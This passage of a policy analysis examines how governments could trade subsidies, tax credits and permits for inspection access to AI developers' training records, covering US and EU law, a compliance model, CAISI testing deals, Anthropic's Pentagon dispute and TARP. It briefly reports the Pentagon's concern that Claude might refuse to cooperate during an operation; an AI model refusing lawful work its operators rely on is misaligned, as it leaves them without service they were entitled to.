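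In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), clinics and doctors challenged rules that barred projects funded by a federal family-planning programme from counselling patients about abortion or referring them for one. The Court upheld the rules by five votes to four, reasoning that the government had merely chosen to pay for some services and not others. Clinics could still offer abortion counselling if they kept it physically and financially separate from the funded project.

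The Court reached the opposite result in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013). Congress had funded groups fighting HIV and AIDS abroad on condition that they adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Court struck down the condition by six votes to two, because a group cannot profess one belief in its funded work and another elsewhere. It also warned that the government cannot make a condition constitutional just by calling it part of the programme's definition.

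Project-bound access raises little difficulty under these cases, since the government is checking work it paid for. Firm-wide access extends beyond the funded programme, as the policy on prostitution did, but showing an inspector its training logs does not require a developer to profess any belief. The developer would have a stronger case if the clause required it to endorse the government's view of AI risk, or if officials used inspections to punish it for opinions in its models' output.

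*Rumsfeld v. Forum for Academic and Institutional Rights* (2006) is a closer precedent because it concerned access. Congress had made much of a university's federal funding depend on admitting military recruiters on the same terms as other employers. If the law school alone refused, the whole university could lose money. The Court unanimously upheld the condition, reasoning that Congress could have directly ordered universities to admit the recruiters. A firm-wide inspection clause would be safest if it required no more than Congress could require of every developer by law. The precedent is limited, however, because the recruiters came to interview students, not to search the university's files.

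Officials still disagree about how far funding conditions should reach. EducationCounsel's *Overview FAQs of OMBs Proposed Regulations on Federal Financial Assistance* (2026) contrasts two pending proposals that target diversity programmes and immigration. The OMB proposal would generally cover only federally funded conduct, while the General Services Administration proposal would also restrict what recipients do outside funded programmes. If the broader proposal takes effect and survives in court, future governments will find it easier to defend firm-wide conditions.

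### Consent to a search

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects businesses against unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if a business refuses them entry. The Court recognised an exception for industries with a long history of close regulation, such as alcohol and firearms, but that exception would be hard to extend to AI development today. Inspectors don't need a warrant if the company consents, so a government has to know how much a company can agree to in advance.

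The main precedent for consent by contract is *Zap v. United States* (1946). Zap was an engineer who did experimental aviation work for the Navy under contracts that let the government inspect his accounts and records. Federal agents auditing his books found evidence that he had overcharged for a test pilot's work, and prosecutors used it to convict him. The Supreme Court held that Zap had given up any claim to privacy in business documents related to the contracts when he agreed to inspection in order to win the work. The Court later vacated the judgment on other grounds, which weakens the precedent, although courts have continued to cite its reasoning.

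By the same reasoning, a developer that accepts a subsidy could agree to let the government inspect the subsidised project's invoices and training logs. *Zap* gives less support for inspecting work that private investors paid for, because the Court referred only to documents related to the contracts. A contract that expressly covered privately funded training would make the company's consent clear, but the government would still have to persuade a court that it may require that consent as a condition of the subsidy.

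*Wyman v. James* (1971) suggests what would make such a demand reasonable. Barbara James, a mother in New York, lost her welfare benefits when she refused to let a caseworker visit her home. The Court upheld the state's decision 6–3. It held that the visit was not a search in the constitutional sense and would have been reasonable even if it were one. The state had an interest in the child's welfare and in how the family used public money. Caseworkers gave notice and could not force their way in, and a parent who refused them lost the aid but faced no criminal penalty.

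An AI developer with lawyers and other sources of money consents more freely than a mother who depends on welfare, as in Wyman v. James. The public also has an interest in whether the developer's models are safe, not only in how it spends a grant. But the caseworker wanted to visit the household that the state was supporting, and James did not have to repay past benefits when she refused. Clawing back several billion dollars would look more like a punishment for refusing a search.

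Lower courts have also limited how far governments can rely on consent. Florida required all applicants for a welfare programme to take a drug test and sign a consent form. In *Lebron v. Secretary, Florida Department of Children and Families* (2014), a federal appeals court held that the state could not make an unreasonable search lawful by making consent a condition of benefits. A clause allowing firm-wide inspection would therefore have to be reasonable in itself. Courts would be more likely to accept one that gave notice, limited what inspectors could copy and tied each request to a stated danger.

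If the public support is a permit, the Constitution's protection of property matters too. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California had taken property from farms by making them admit union organisers. But it added that a government may require access in return for a permit if the access is related and roughly proportionate to the effects of the permitted activity, and that reasonable health and safety inspections should easily qualify. An agency that permits a data centre's generators could clearly inspect them, but it would struggle to justify reading training records on that basis.

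People can usually withdraw consent to an ordinary search while it is under way. A company that has agreed by contract to allow inspections breaches the contract if it refuses them, but the inspectors probably still can't force their way in without a court order. Under the grant rules on eCFR, the agency can withhold payments, disallow costs, terminate the award or start proceedings to bar the recipient from future awards. The recipient can also terminate the award by written notice, but it must still give access to the award's records for as long as it keeps them. A developer that terminates its award can therefore keep inspectors away from its later work, but not from the records of what the grant paid for.

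### Conditions added after an award

In April 2025, the Trump administration demanded new commitments from Harvard University in return for research money it had already awarded. The demands included changes to governance and hiring, and audits of the viewpoints of faculty, students and staff. When Harvard refused, the government froze $2.2 billion in grants and $60 million in contracts, and later terminated them, according to Harvard Gazette's *Court victory for Harvard in research funding fight* (2025), the university's own account. In September 2025, District Judge Allison Burroughs ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech and ignored legally required procedures.

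The proposed audits would have inspected people's opinions. A government that asked Harvard how many chip-hours it had used would not have the same constitutional problem, but it could still lose if it skipped the required procedures. KSAT's *Appeals court weighs judge's authority to restore Trump administration funding cuts* (2026) reported that when the First Circuit heard the government's appeal on 5 October 2026, Judge Sandra Lynch said there had been no findings and no investigation before the terminations.

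The appeal mostly concerns which court can restore the money. The government's lawyer argued that "there's no First Amendment right to money", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Trump Administration Asks First Circuit to Reinstate Harvard Funding Cuts* (2026). He said Harvard had a contract dispute that belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims for money against the government. Harvard's lawyer replied that the government accepted the district court's power over the letters freezing the grants and could not treat the termination letters differently, according to Harvard Magazine's *Trump Administration Asks Appeals Court to Restore Harvard Funding Cuts*. The judges did not rule immediately, and Harvard has been receiving the money in the meantime.

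Researchers at the University of California have so far won on similar grounds. A federal appeals court held that agencies had probably violated free speech by terminating grants for viewpoints the government disliked. The Supreme Court declined to hear the government's appeal in November 2026. The agencies must therefore keep funding $59 million in grants for now, according to Mint's *Trump Rejected by Supreme Court in Bid to End ‘DEI’ Grants*. Legal 500's *DEI-Related Grant Terminations Remain Blocked After Supreme Court Declines To Review* (2026) explains that recipients without a free-speech claim had to go to the Court of Federal Claims. Another appeals court has lifted an injunction against the same presidential orders, so the law differs between regions. An AI developer that lost a grant for refusing a new inspection clause would probably have no free-speech claim. It could seek money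 but would struggle to get the grant restored.

*New Jersey v. OMB*, a case about timing, is more useful to such a developer. Agencies had been ending grants under a rule that allows termination if an award "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities". Twenty states, three governors and the District of Columbia asked a Massachusetts court whether the rule covered priorities adopted after the award. The plaintiffs held at least 1,180 active grants, worth more than $5.39 billion, and terminations were continuing, according to District Judge Indira Talwani's *Memorandum & Order* (2026). She ruled for them on 17 July 2026. She reasoned that the grant rules as a whole require agencies to set out their goals and priorities before making an award, according to the law firm Dorsey's *court limits termination of existing grants*.

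Suppose an agency gives a developer a three-year grant in January and decides in June that it wants to see all the developer's training records. Under Talwani's ruling, the agency could not terminate the grant merely because the developer did not meet this new priority. It could offer something in return for an amendment, or put an access clause in its next award. National Law Review's *No Take-Backs* (2026) notes that the ruling still lets agencies change their priorities for future awards. The Supreme Court set a similar limit on federal grants to states in *Pennhurst v. Halderman* (1981), saying that Congress could not surprise states that had accepted the money with retroactive conditions.

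Other judges have since supported this limit. In September 2026, a Massachusetts court relied partly on it to strike down a directive that the Education Department had used to end 104 of 109 grants in two teacher-training programmes (National Law Review, *Federal Court Strikes Down Mass Termination of Education Grants Tied to DEI*). In December, the First Circuit let a Massachusetts judgment against terminations based solely on the president's current priorities stand during the government's appeal (Ferrarin 2026, *1st Circ. Won't Halt Mass. Ruling Foiling Grant Terminations*).

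OMB's May 2026 proposal, *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026), would change the rules to let agencies end discretionary grants whenever doing so suited their interests, as National Law Review's *OMB Proposes Significant Revisions to the Uniform Guidance for Grants and Agreements* (2026) explains. Congress has barred OMB from finalizing the proposal before 11 December 2026, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026). If the proposal takes effect, an agency could press a developer to accept inspection during a grant by threatening to end it. But developers might then value grants less, because they could lose them at any time, and concede less to get them.

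### Audit rights over EU money

The EU makes consent to inspection a general condition of its funding. Its Financial Regulation requires anyone who receives EU funds to give the necessary access to the responsible EU officials, the European Court of Auditors, OLAF (the EU's anti-fraud office) and, where it has jurisdiction, the European Public Prosecutor's Office. Recipients must also make sure that others involved in spending the money grant equivalent rights, so a company can't put the relevant accounts out of reach by hiring a subcontractor.

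OLAF's investigators can visit a company's premises, copy its accounts and computer data, and check whether it did the work it charged for. They follow the procedures of the member state they are in, and national authorities must help them if the company resists. Recipients generally must keep records for five years after the final payment, or three years for grants of up to €60,000.

Suppose a company charges the EU for 500,000 GPU hours used to train a translation model. Investigators could compare that claim with the cloud provider's invoices and the training logs. They might also examine some of the company's private accounts to check whether it had charged another funder for the same hours. But they would have no general right to examine a different model that investors had paid for, or to test whether the translation model could help someone build a weapon.

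Companies across the EU routinely agree to let officials enter their premises and copy their files in return for public money. These powers exist to protect the EU's budget, and investigators cannot use them for a general safety inspection. A funder that wanted to verify AI development could use much the same procedures, but it would need a new legal purpose and inspectors who understood training records as well as accounts.

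### International inspectors and trade secrets

A developer can agree in its contract with the government to admit foreign or international inspectors, and US and English law both allow the contract to give those inspectors the right to enforce that promise. American courts rarely infer such a right from a government contract, so the clause would have to state it explicitly. Once the inspectors have accepted or relied on the promise, the government and the developer may need their consent to remove it. That requirement could have obstructed a deal like the one in which Commerce and Intel deleted their inspection clause.

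Under the ordinary grant rules, federal officials can send "authorized representatives" to examine records. An agency might appoint international experts as these representatives, but they would see only what was pertinent to the award. The CHIPS Act (statute on GovInfo) has a consent exception to its confidentiality rule, which is a better model for sharing findings. An AI funding law could similarly let developers consent to disclosure to an international body.

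Congress was more cautious about the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty that lets international inspectors into private chemical plants. The 1998 US law implementing the treaty requires officials to ask the owner for consent and seek a warrant if the owner refuses. It also bars the government from requiring anyone to waive constitutional rights for the treaty's purposes as a condition of a federal contract or benefit. If Congress put the same ban in a law implementing an AI treaty, agencies could not use subsidies to buy a developer's consent to searches under that treaty.

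Foreign inspectors create further legal problems. Under US export controls, a company that shows controlled technology to a foreign national can be exporting it even if the technology never leaves the building, so an inspection might need an export licence. International officials also usually have immunity from lawsuits, so a developer might have nobody to sue if they leaked its secrets. Congress addressed this in the 1998 law by letting companies claim compensation from the US government for harm the chemical inspectors cause.

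Federal employees commit a crime if they disclose trade secrets without legal authority, but that law would not ordinarily cover the staff of an international body, so the contract or treaty would have to impose its own duty of secrecy. Records that a recipient gives an agency under an ordinary grant are generally subject to the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets the public request government documents. Trade secrets are exempt, though a company may have to argue that its records qualify. Congress fully exempted information from the records that recipients supply under the CHIPS Act's expansion ban, and developers would probably ask for the same. Reading files on the company's premises would also help keep them confidential, because FOIA generally does not apply to records that stay under a recipient's control.

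The government also has to settle the terms of secrecy before a company hands over its information. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), Monsanto objected to regulators' plans to disclose test data it had submitted to get its pesticides approved. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property. Monsanto had no claim over data it had submitted when the law allowed disclosure, but it could seek compensation for data it had submitted when the law guaranteed confidentiality. If a government promised to keep a developer's training records secret and later gave them to a foreign inspectorate, the developer could make the same claim.

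## When public support is worth more than the cost of access

A lawful inspection clause can still fail, either because developers refuse to sign it or because a developer signs, takes the money and then shuts inspectors out. A simple model can separate these two problems. The support that persuades a firm to sign has much less influence on it after the government has paid.

### Signing up and staying in

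The model uses nine quantities, all in money except for p, which is a probability.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| S | Value of the support, or what the firm would pay to get the same benefit elsewhere |
| L | Leak risk, or the chance that inspection exposes secrets multiplied by the damage |
| D | Cost of any delay that inspection causes |
| W | Cost of staff time |
| K | Cost of the access that the firm still owes at a later date |
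| R | Amount the funder can demand back |
| p | Chance that the funder actually recovers R |
| F | Future support the firm would lose by leaving |
| G | Value of the standing with the government that the firm would lose by leaving |

A firm that means to keep its promise signs if the support is worth more than the access costs:

S > L + D + W

Once it has the support, it keeps complying only while its exit cost is higher than the cost of the remaining access:

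pR + F + G > K

S does not appear in the second condition because by then the firm has the support whether it complies or not. The government may not be able to recover a one-off payment, so only a fraction of its value counts under F. Unpaid instalments count in full because the government can withhold them.

Suppose a government offers a firm $60 million for ten years of access that will cost the firm $5 million a year. The firm signs because the offer exceeds its total cost of $50 million. If the government pays everything on the first day and has a 50% chance of enforcing repayment, leaving the next day would cost the firm an expected $30 million and save it $50 million. The firm would leave unless it valued its standing at more than $20 million. If the government instead paid $6 million at the end of each year, the firm's remaining payments would always exceed its remaining costs, so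 it would stay even if the government could not recover any money already paid.

If the clawback keeps its full value and a year of access always costs the firm the same, the up-front grant becomes safer over time, because the firm has less access left to provide. But a fast-growing AI developer has more valuable secrets to protect every year, so each year of access may cost it more than the last.

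The chance of repayment, p, is probably lower than the written terms suggest. Officials have to notice the breach, decide to act on it, and then win or settle. If the chances of these steps are 80%, 50% and 75%, p is 30%. Officials may also waive the duty, as Commerce did with Intel's inspection clause.

Weak enforcement attracts firms that do not intend to comply. A firm that would lose $100 million by granting access should turn down a $60 million grant. But if the chance of having to repay the grant is only 20% and the firm cares little about its standing, it could take the money, withdraw immediately and expect to repay $12 million on average. So when the grant is paid up front, a firm's signature is poor evidence that it will admit inspectors.

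### Three hypothetical firms

The table applies the model to three invented firms, with amounts in millions of dollars. The rows from K down describe each firm after it has used its support.

| | University group | Start-up | Leading developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support offered | Computing time | Subsidised chips | Land, power and permits |
| S | 2 | 30 | 2,000 |
| L + D + W | 0.1 | 12 | 1,200 |
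| K | 0.05 | 25 | 1,600 |
| R | 2 | 30 | 2,000 |
| F | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| G | 0.2 | 4 | 400 |
| Exit cost if p is 10% | 1.4 | 7 | 600 |
| Exit cost if p is 50% | 2.2 | 19 | 1,400 |
| Exit cost if p is 90% | 3 | 31 | 2,200 |
| The firm stays if | p has any value | p is above 70% | p is above 60% |

The university group publishes most of its work, so a leak would do it little harm. It stays in the program even if the government has no chance of recovering anything, because it hopes to win another allocation. It might leave if it had to pay for a thorough outside audit, which can cost $1 million or more.

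The start-up faces a 2% chance of a leak that would cost it $400 million, so L is $8 million. Delay costs another $3 million and staff time $1 million. While the start-up still has half its chip time left, it would lose at least $15 million by leaving, so it complies. It then uses up the chip time and raises private money, and its model becomes valuable enough that a leak would cost $1 billion. Now it stays only if the chance of repayment is above 70%. If it wanted another $30 million of public chip time, it would stay however low that chance was.

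For the leading developer, a 1% chance of a leak costing $100 billion gives an expected loss, L, of $1 billion. Delay adds $150 million and staff time $50 million, so access costs it $1.2 billion in total. It would refuse a $500 million grant but accept land, power and permits worth $2 billion. A few years later, a leak would cost $140 billion, and the developer would keep providing access only if the chance of having to repay the support for quitting were above 60%. If it valued its standing at more than $1.6 billion, it would continue without any threat of repayment.

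These answers depend heavily on the leak risk, which nobody can estimate well. If better inspection methods cut the chance of a leak from 1% to 0.25%, the leading developer's cost of access would fall to $450 million, and it would accept the $500 million grant. Governments could therefore get more from making inspection safer than from increasing the subsidy.

### Public money beside private money

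Congress provided $39 billion for CHIPS Act manufacturing incentives, to be spent over several years. In the spring of 2026, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together planned to spend about $725 billion on capital investment that year. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) put the range at $720–740 billion as of 30 October. The four companies spent more than $210 billion between July and September, and at that rate they spend $39 billion in about 17 days. The annual figures are company forecasts and include investment unrelated to AI.

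Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had run-rate revenue of about $81 billion on 31 October, up from $71 billion a month earlier, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026). A run rate projects recent business over a full year, and this one works out to about $1.6 billion a week. Anthropic's reported third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion gives a lower figure of $1.3 billion a week. Run rates are not audited as annual revenue, and quarterly figures are not usually fully audited either. At these rates, Intel's whole CHIPS Act award of $7.865 billion, the largest manufacturing grant in the programme, would equal only five or six weeks of Anthropic's revenue.

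Anthropic also had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and a share offering in November raised another $81.3 billion (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). It has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. A developer in this position would still like cheaper data centres, but it doesn't depend on a government grant.

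A week of revenue greatly overstates the cost of a week's delay, because customers could keep using existing models while inspectors held up a new one. If the new model would have raised Anthropic's revenue by 10%, a week's delay would postpone roughly $156 million. Customers who waited would still pay later, so the company would permanently lose only the revenue that went to rivals or that the model no longer had time to bring in before a better one replaced it.

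Delays can also leave expensive chips idle. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or about $344 million a week, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). An inspection that idled a tenth of that capacity for a week would waste about $34 million. The company already accepts some delays for its own reasons. It disclosed in its prospectus that it had postponed training a powerful model over security concerns.

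### What OpenAI asked for and disavowed

In a letter to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy on 27 October 2025, OpenAI asked the administration to work with Congress to extend the 35% chip tax credit to AI data centres, server makers and electrical grid components, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025). Samaa TV reported that OpenAI also proposed faster permits and environmental reviews, and a national reserve of materials such as copper and aluminium.

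Warren (2026), a US senator critical of OpenAI, quotes the letter as recommending "grants, cost-sharing agreements, loans, or loan guarantees" to expand American manufacturing, including grid components. On 5 November, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested in an interview that the federal government could provide a "backstop" to help finance chips for data centres. After a public outcry, chief executive Sam Altman wrote the next day that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres.

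Altman did not withdraw the request for the tax credit. According to Business Day (2025), he called it "super different than loan guarantees to OpenAI" and argued that rebuilding American industry would help many companies, including his own. Warren objects that OpenAI would still benefit substantially from industry-wide loans and guarantees. She is right that OpenAI's costs would fall, but a guarantee could leave taxpayers with its debts if it failed, while a tax credit costs the government a known share of each investment.

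The credit would be large enough to persuade the hypothetical leading developer to grant access. On $10 billion of qualifying investment, it would be worth $3.5 billion, almost three times that firm's initial cost of access. A developer that kept building would also keep claiming new credits, so the government would have future support to withhold. If Congress extends the credit beyond chipmaking, it could require inspections at the same time, while developers still want something from Congress.

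### Other benefits that money cannot easily buy

More than 30 US states have exempted data-centre equipment from sales tax. At a tax rate of 6%, an operator that buys $10 billion of chips and servers saves $600 million, and it can save a similar amount each time it replaces them. A state can therefore enforce the compliance condition by denying the next exemption, without having to recover the last one. Virginia, which has the largest concentration of data centres, has required operators to sign an agreement with its economic development agency and meet targets for investment and jobs. The same kind of agreement could require operators to allow inspections.

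But states compete for data centres. If Virginia asked for access to training records and a neighbouring state did not, a developer could build in the neighbouring state and still get a tax exemption. As with federal land, the agreement would also have to bind developers who rent chips from the building's owner. Few states have staff who could interpret training logs, so a state would probably need federal help to use its access.

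A power connection can be worth more than a tax exemption. Suppose a data centre would earn $200 million a month after costs, and the government can get it connected a year early. The developer would receive $2.4 billion sooner, but it would have earned much of that later anyway. If rivals would have permanently taken a third of the business during the delay, the early connection is worth about $800 million. Access would initially cost the hypothetical developer $1.2 billion, so it would refuse an offer of the connection alone, but it might accept if the government added land and permits.

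Once the power is on, a government would find it hard to cut off, so its leverage would again depend on having later phases of construction to approve or refuse. Those phases keep F above zero for as long as the developer wants to expand, but the leverage ends when the site is complete.

Credit support has become more attractive as companies spend more than they earn. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together had negative free cash flow of $45.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Financial Times reporting cited in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Alphabet planned to raise $85 billion by selling securities, and Meta $95 billion. A government guarantee that lowered the interest rate on a $10 billion loan by two percentage points would save a company $200 million a year. Cancelling the guarantee partway through the loan would mainly hurt the lender,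 so a government would have to enforce the access condition by refusing to guarantee the company's next loan.

### Model access without payment

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI apparently did not need a subsidy to let the US government test their models. NIST's announcement of 5 May 2026, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, mentions no payment in either direction. The companies agreed to evaluations before and after release. Developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards for these tests, so that officials can see what a model can do.

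If no money was involved, the model would imply that the cost of access was low and the value of standing was high. Testing a finished AI model exposes far less than reading training logs or interviewing engineers, so L is small. The companies also had reasons to stay on good terms with the government. Engadget's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to provide US government with early AI* says they signed a day after the New York Times reported that the White House was considering tighter oversight of AI, and suggests they preferred a deal to the treatment Anthropic had received in its dispute with the Pentagon.

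The timing is suggestive, but the companies must have negotiated for longer than a day. They may also have wanted the tests, since government specialists can find dangerous capabilities that a company has missed. The agreements show that a developer may give narrow access for little or no money, but not whether it would open its training records on the same terms.

Anthropic has gone further by promising to let outside evaluators work inside the company as "embedded evaluators". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi concludes from the company's prospectus that it will do this unilaterally but will slow development only if the rest of the industry does too. Some leading developers may therefore put a lower cost on access than the hypothetical developer does. A government could try to turn such promises into contracts before offering to pay for them, because a company can drop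 a voluntary promise without repaying anything.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In July 2025, Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, according to an opinion article in Fortune (2026). The company barred the military from using Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department in January 2026 to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts, and on 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept it. The company refused on 26 February, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion.

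On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which went further than letting the contract lapse. Three days later the department ordered the company's products removed within 180 days. The designation, made under two laws, also let the government prohibit its contractors from using Claude, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains.

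Anthropic challenged both designations and won one of the cases. In August, District Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had acted unlawfully and wanted to make an example of the company for its "arrogance" in criticising the government, according to Fortune (2026). On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. The judges held that the law behind it did not require the company to have hostile intentions, and they accepted the Pentagon's concern that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

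Anthropic's head of public sector sales expected an immediate loss of more than $150 million in annual recurring revenue. More than $500 million in public-sector revenue was at risk if defence contractors also left, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. In March the company told Judge Lin that its losses that year could reach billions of dollars (Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool*). These figures are forecasts, and Anthropic had an incentive to stress the damage because it was asking a court for urgent help.

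Doubling Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 gives about $32.6 billion a year, so the smaller estimates of $150 million and $500 million are only about 0.5% and 1.5% of annual revenue. The company's later growth suggests that the dispute did not severely damage its commercial business, although it might have grown faster without the dispute. Its October prospectus still listed the dispute among the risks to investors (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

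The case is evidence that a leading developer will turn down government money when it strongly objects to a condition, but it is weaker evidence of how developers would respond to inspection. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to give up limits on how customers use its model that the company had publicly defended on principle. A request for training records would raise concerns about secrecy and delay, and a company that has promised to admit embedded evaluators might well agree to it.

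It also shows that refusing can hurt a developer well beyond the contract in dispute. A government that wanted verification access might be tempted to use the same threat, which would make G very large. But according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, 17 former national security officials warned in an October court filing that penalties of this kind would discourage developers from adopting safeguards. Developers might also fear inspectors more if they thought officials would use inspection findings in an unrelated dispute. The threat would then raise the cost of access as well as what developers lose by leaving.

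Good standing with the government is also an uncertain reward. Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let the Commerce Department's AI centre test its models, as MeriTalk notes, but the Pentagon later designated it a supply chain risk. A developer that opens its records to one department can't be sure that another will treat it better.

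## How long funding conditions lasted in banking, health, biology and nuclear energy

The largest American banks took public money in October 2008 and accepted limits on executive pay in return. Several had repaid it by the following June, which freed them from the limits. A nuclear power plant near Karachi stayed open to international inspectors for more than 40 years after its Canadian supplier stopped supplying it. The exit-cost model would predict this difference, since the banks could end their obligations by repaying the money and Pakistan could not. Medicare, the US rules on genetic engineering and the government's rights over inventions it has funded provide further tests of the model.

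### Banks that left within a year

The Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP) was the US government's main rescue fund in the financial crisis. Under its programme for banks, the Treasury invested $204.9 billion in 707 institutions, according to *Exiting TARP* (2011), an audit by the fund's special inspector general (SIGTARP). In return, the Treasury received preferred shares paying 5% a year in dividends for the first five years and 9% after that. Nine of the largest institutions agreed to take a combined $125 billion at a meeting with the Treasury secretary on 13 October 2008. *An Assessment of TARP Assistance to Financial Institutions* (Calomiris and Khan, 2015) points out that officials pressured the largest banks to take part, so their consent is poor evidence that they liked the terms.

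The limit on pay, the condition most relevant to exit, applied only while a bank still had obligations to the Treasury, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Executive Compensation Program Overview*. The June 2009 rules capped bonuses at a third of total pay for the five senior executives and 20 other best-paid employees of any bank that had received more than $500 million, according to a U.S. Treasury summary.

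According to the National Law Journal (2009), the Treasury admitted to Congress in December 2008 that it had no process for making sure that banks complied with these limits. A lawyer quoted there said that banks were complying anyway because executives risked criminal penalties. The Treasury later appointed a Special Master for pay, who could review past payments and had to try to negotiate the return of any that were contrary to the public interest. But he could not force anyone to repay, according to the U.S. Treasury.

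Under the original contracts, banks generally could not repay for three years. In February 2009, Congress passed a law that removed this waiting period and tightened the pay limits, which gave banks a stronger reason to leave the program. Nine of the 17 largest recipients left in June. Bank of America, Citigroup and Wells Fargo repaid in December.

According to Chicago Fed figures, 39 of the 189 banks that had joined by the end of 2009 had repaid by then, or 21%. Those 39 had returned $117.6 billion of the group's $184.6 billion, or 64%. A government that counted banks would have thought its conditions were holding up well, even though they no longer applied to most of the money or most of the industry it had wanted to influence.

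Many smaller banks had no choice but to stay in the programme. The Congressional Oversight Panel (2010), which monitored the rescue for Congress, reported that they had limited access to capital markets and that by July 2010 many were struggling to meet their obligations to the Treasury. By the end of August 2011, 219 institutions had fully repaid and left.

### Did the pay limits cause the exit?

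Bankers said at the time that limits on pay were one reason they wanted to leave the bailout program. Citigroup's chief executive told SIGTARP, the program's inspector general, that this was a factor for his bank, according to Hyde (2012), who ran SIGTARP's audits. Sheila Bair, who chaired the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, worried that one of Citigroup's requests was "all about compensation". Banks also disliked the stigma of public support and feared that Congress would add further conditions.

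The statistical studies mostly agree that pay influenced banks' decisions, but they separate its effect less clearly from that of the bank's strength. *Escaping TARP* (Wilson and Wu, 2012) found that banks whose chief executives were highly paid in 2008 were significantly more likely to leave early. It also found that the early leavers were larger, with better results, stronger capital and fewer bad loans. *Assessing TARP* (Bayazitova and Shivdasani, 2012) concluded that concerns about pay led banks both to reject the money and to leave the programme, and that strong banks tended to stay out altogether.

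Stronger banks may instead have left early because they could afford to. *The performance of banks around the receipt and repayment of TARP funds* (Cornett, Li and Tehranian, 2013) found that banks that repaid differed in their health before the crisis from banks that fell behind. *The Cohabitation of Institutional Investors with The Government* (Wang, Jory and Ngo) followed 202 listed recipients, of which 170 (84%) had repaid in full by the end of 2013. For each year from 2009 to 2012, it used a logistic regression to relate a bank's characteristics to its chance of repaying, excluding banks that had already repaid. Banks with more capital and higher profits were more likely to repay, and those with more bad assets were less likely. The models correctly classified 77% to 88% of banks.

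Wang and colleagues studied the influence of large investors and did not include executive pay in those models, so their results can't show that pay was unimportant. Regulators also let the largest banks repay and leave only if they met capital targets and could sell new shares, so strong banks would have left first even if every bank was equally eager to escape the pay limits.

Wilson and Wu also report that the first eight recipients had weak capital by one common measure at the end of 2008, raised new capital in 2009, and all at least partly left the program. This counts against the simplest version of the rival explanation, because a bank that sells shares to repay the government is not just returning spare money. But highly paid chief executives tend to run large banks, which can raise money more easily, and no study could assign pay limits to banks at random. The most plausible reading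 is that banks could leave only if they were strong enough, and that pay influenced how hard they tried.

Banks that never took the money provide similar evidence. Cadman, Carter and Lynch examined 263 listed banks approved for support. According to Boston College, 35 of them (13%) turned it down, and these banks tended to pay their chief executives more. They did just as well afterwards as the banks that accepted. Cadman argues in the University of Utah's *New study finds TARP recipients succeed despite exec pay limits* that the limits on executive pay made the programme more efficient, because the money went to banks that needed it. That is good for a rescue but would be bad for verification, because inspectors often most want to see the developers that least need public money.

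### Regulators who wanted the banks to go

Regulators helped the banks leave. In November 2009 the Federal Reserve told the remaining large banks that they could repay quickly if they issued at least $1 of new common shares for every $2 they repaid. For Bank of America, which had received $45 billion, that meant at least $22.5 billion of new shares. Within weeks the regulators relaxed the rule. Of the three banks that repaid in December, only Citigroup met the minimum, and it did so by combining common shares with other kinds of capital.

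SIGTARP attributes the change partly to pressure from the banks and partly to the government's own wish to reduce its stake in them. The Treasury encouraged banks to repay quickly and urged Wells Fargo to speed up. As with Intel's amendment in 2025, the funder had its own reasons to end the arrangement. The banks' regulators did get something in return, because the banks left the program with more and better capital than when they joined.

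Under the bank programme, the Treasury could appoint independent directors to the board of a bank that missed six dividend payments, a condition that resembles inspection more closely than the pay limits do. *The Carrot and the Stick*, a study of these appointments, found that the number of banks missing payments dropped sharply after the fifth. Banks that were short of cash apparently found the money for a dividend when missing it would have allowed the Treasury to appoint directors. The study also found that the appointments improved banks' performance and lowered the chief executive's pay. So banks changed their behaviour to avoid oversight, even when it was probably good for them.

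### Hospitals that need the next payment

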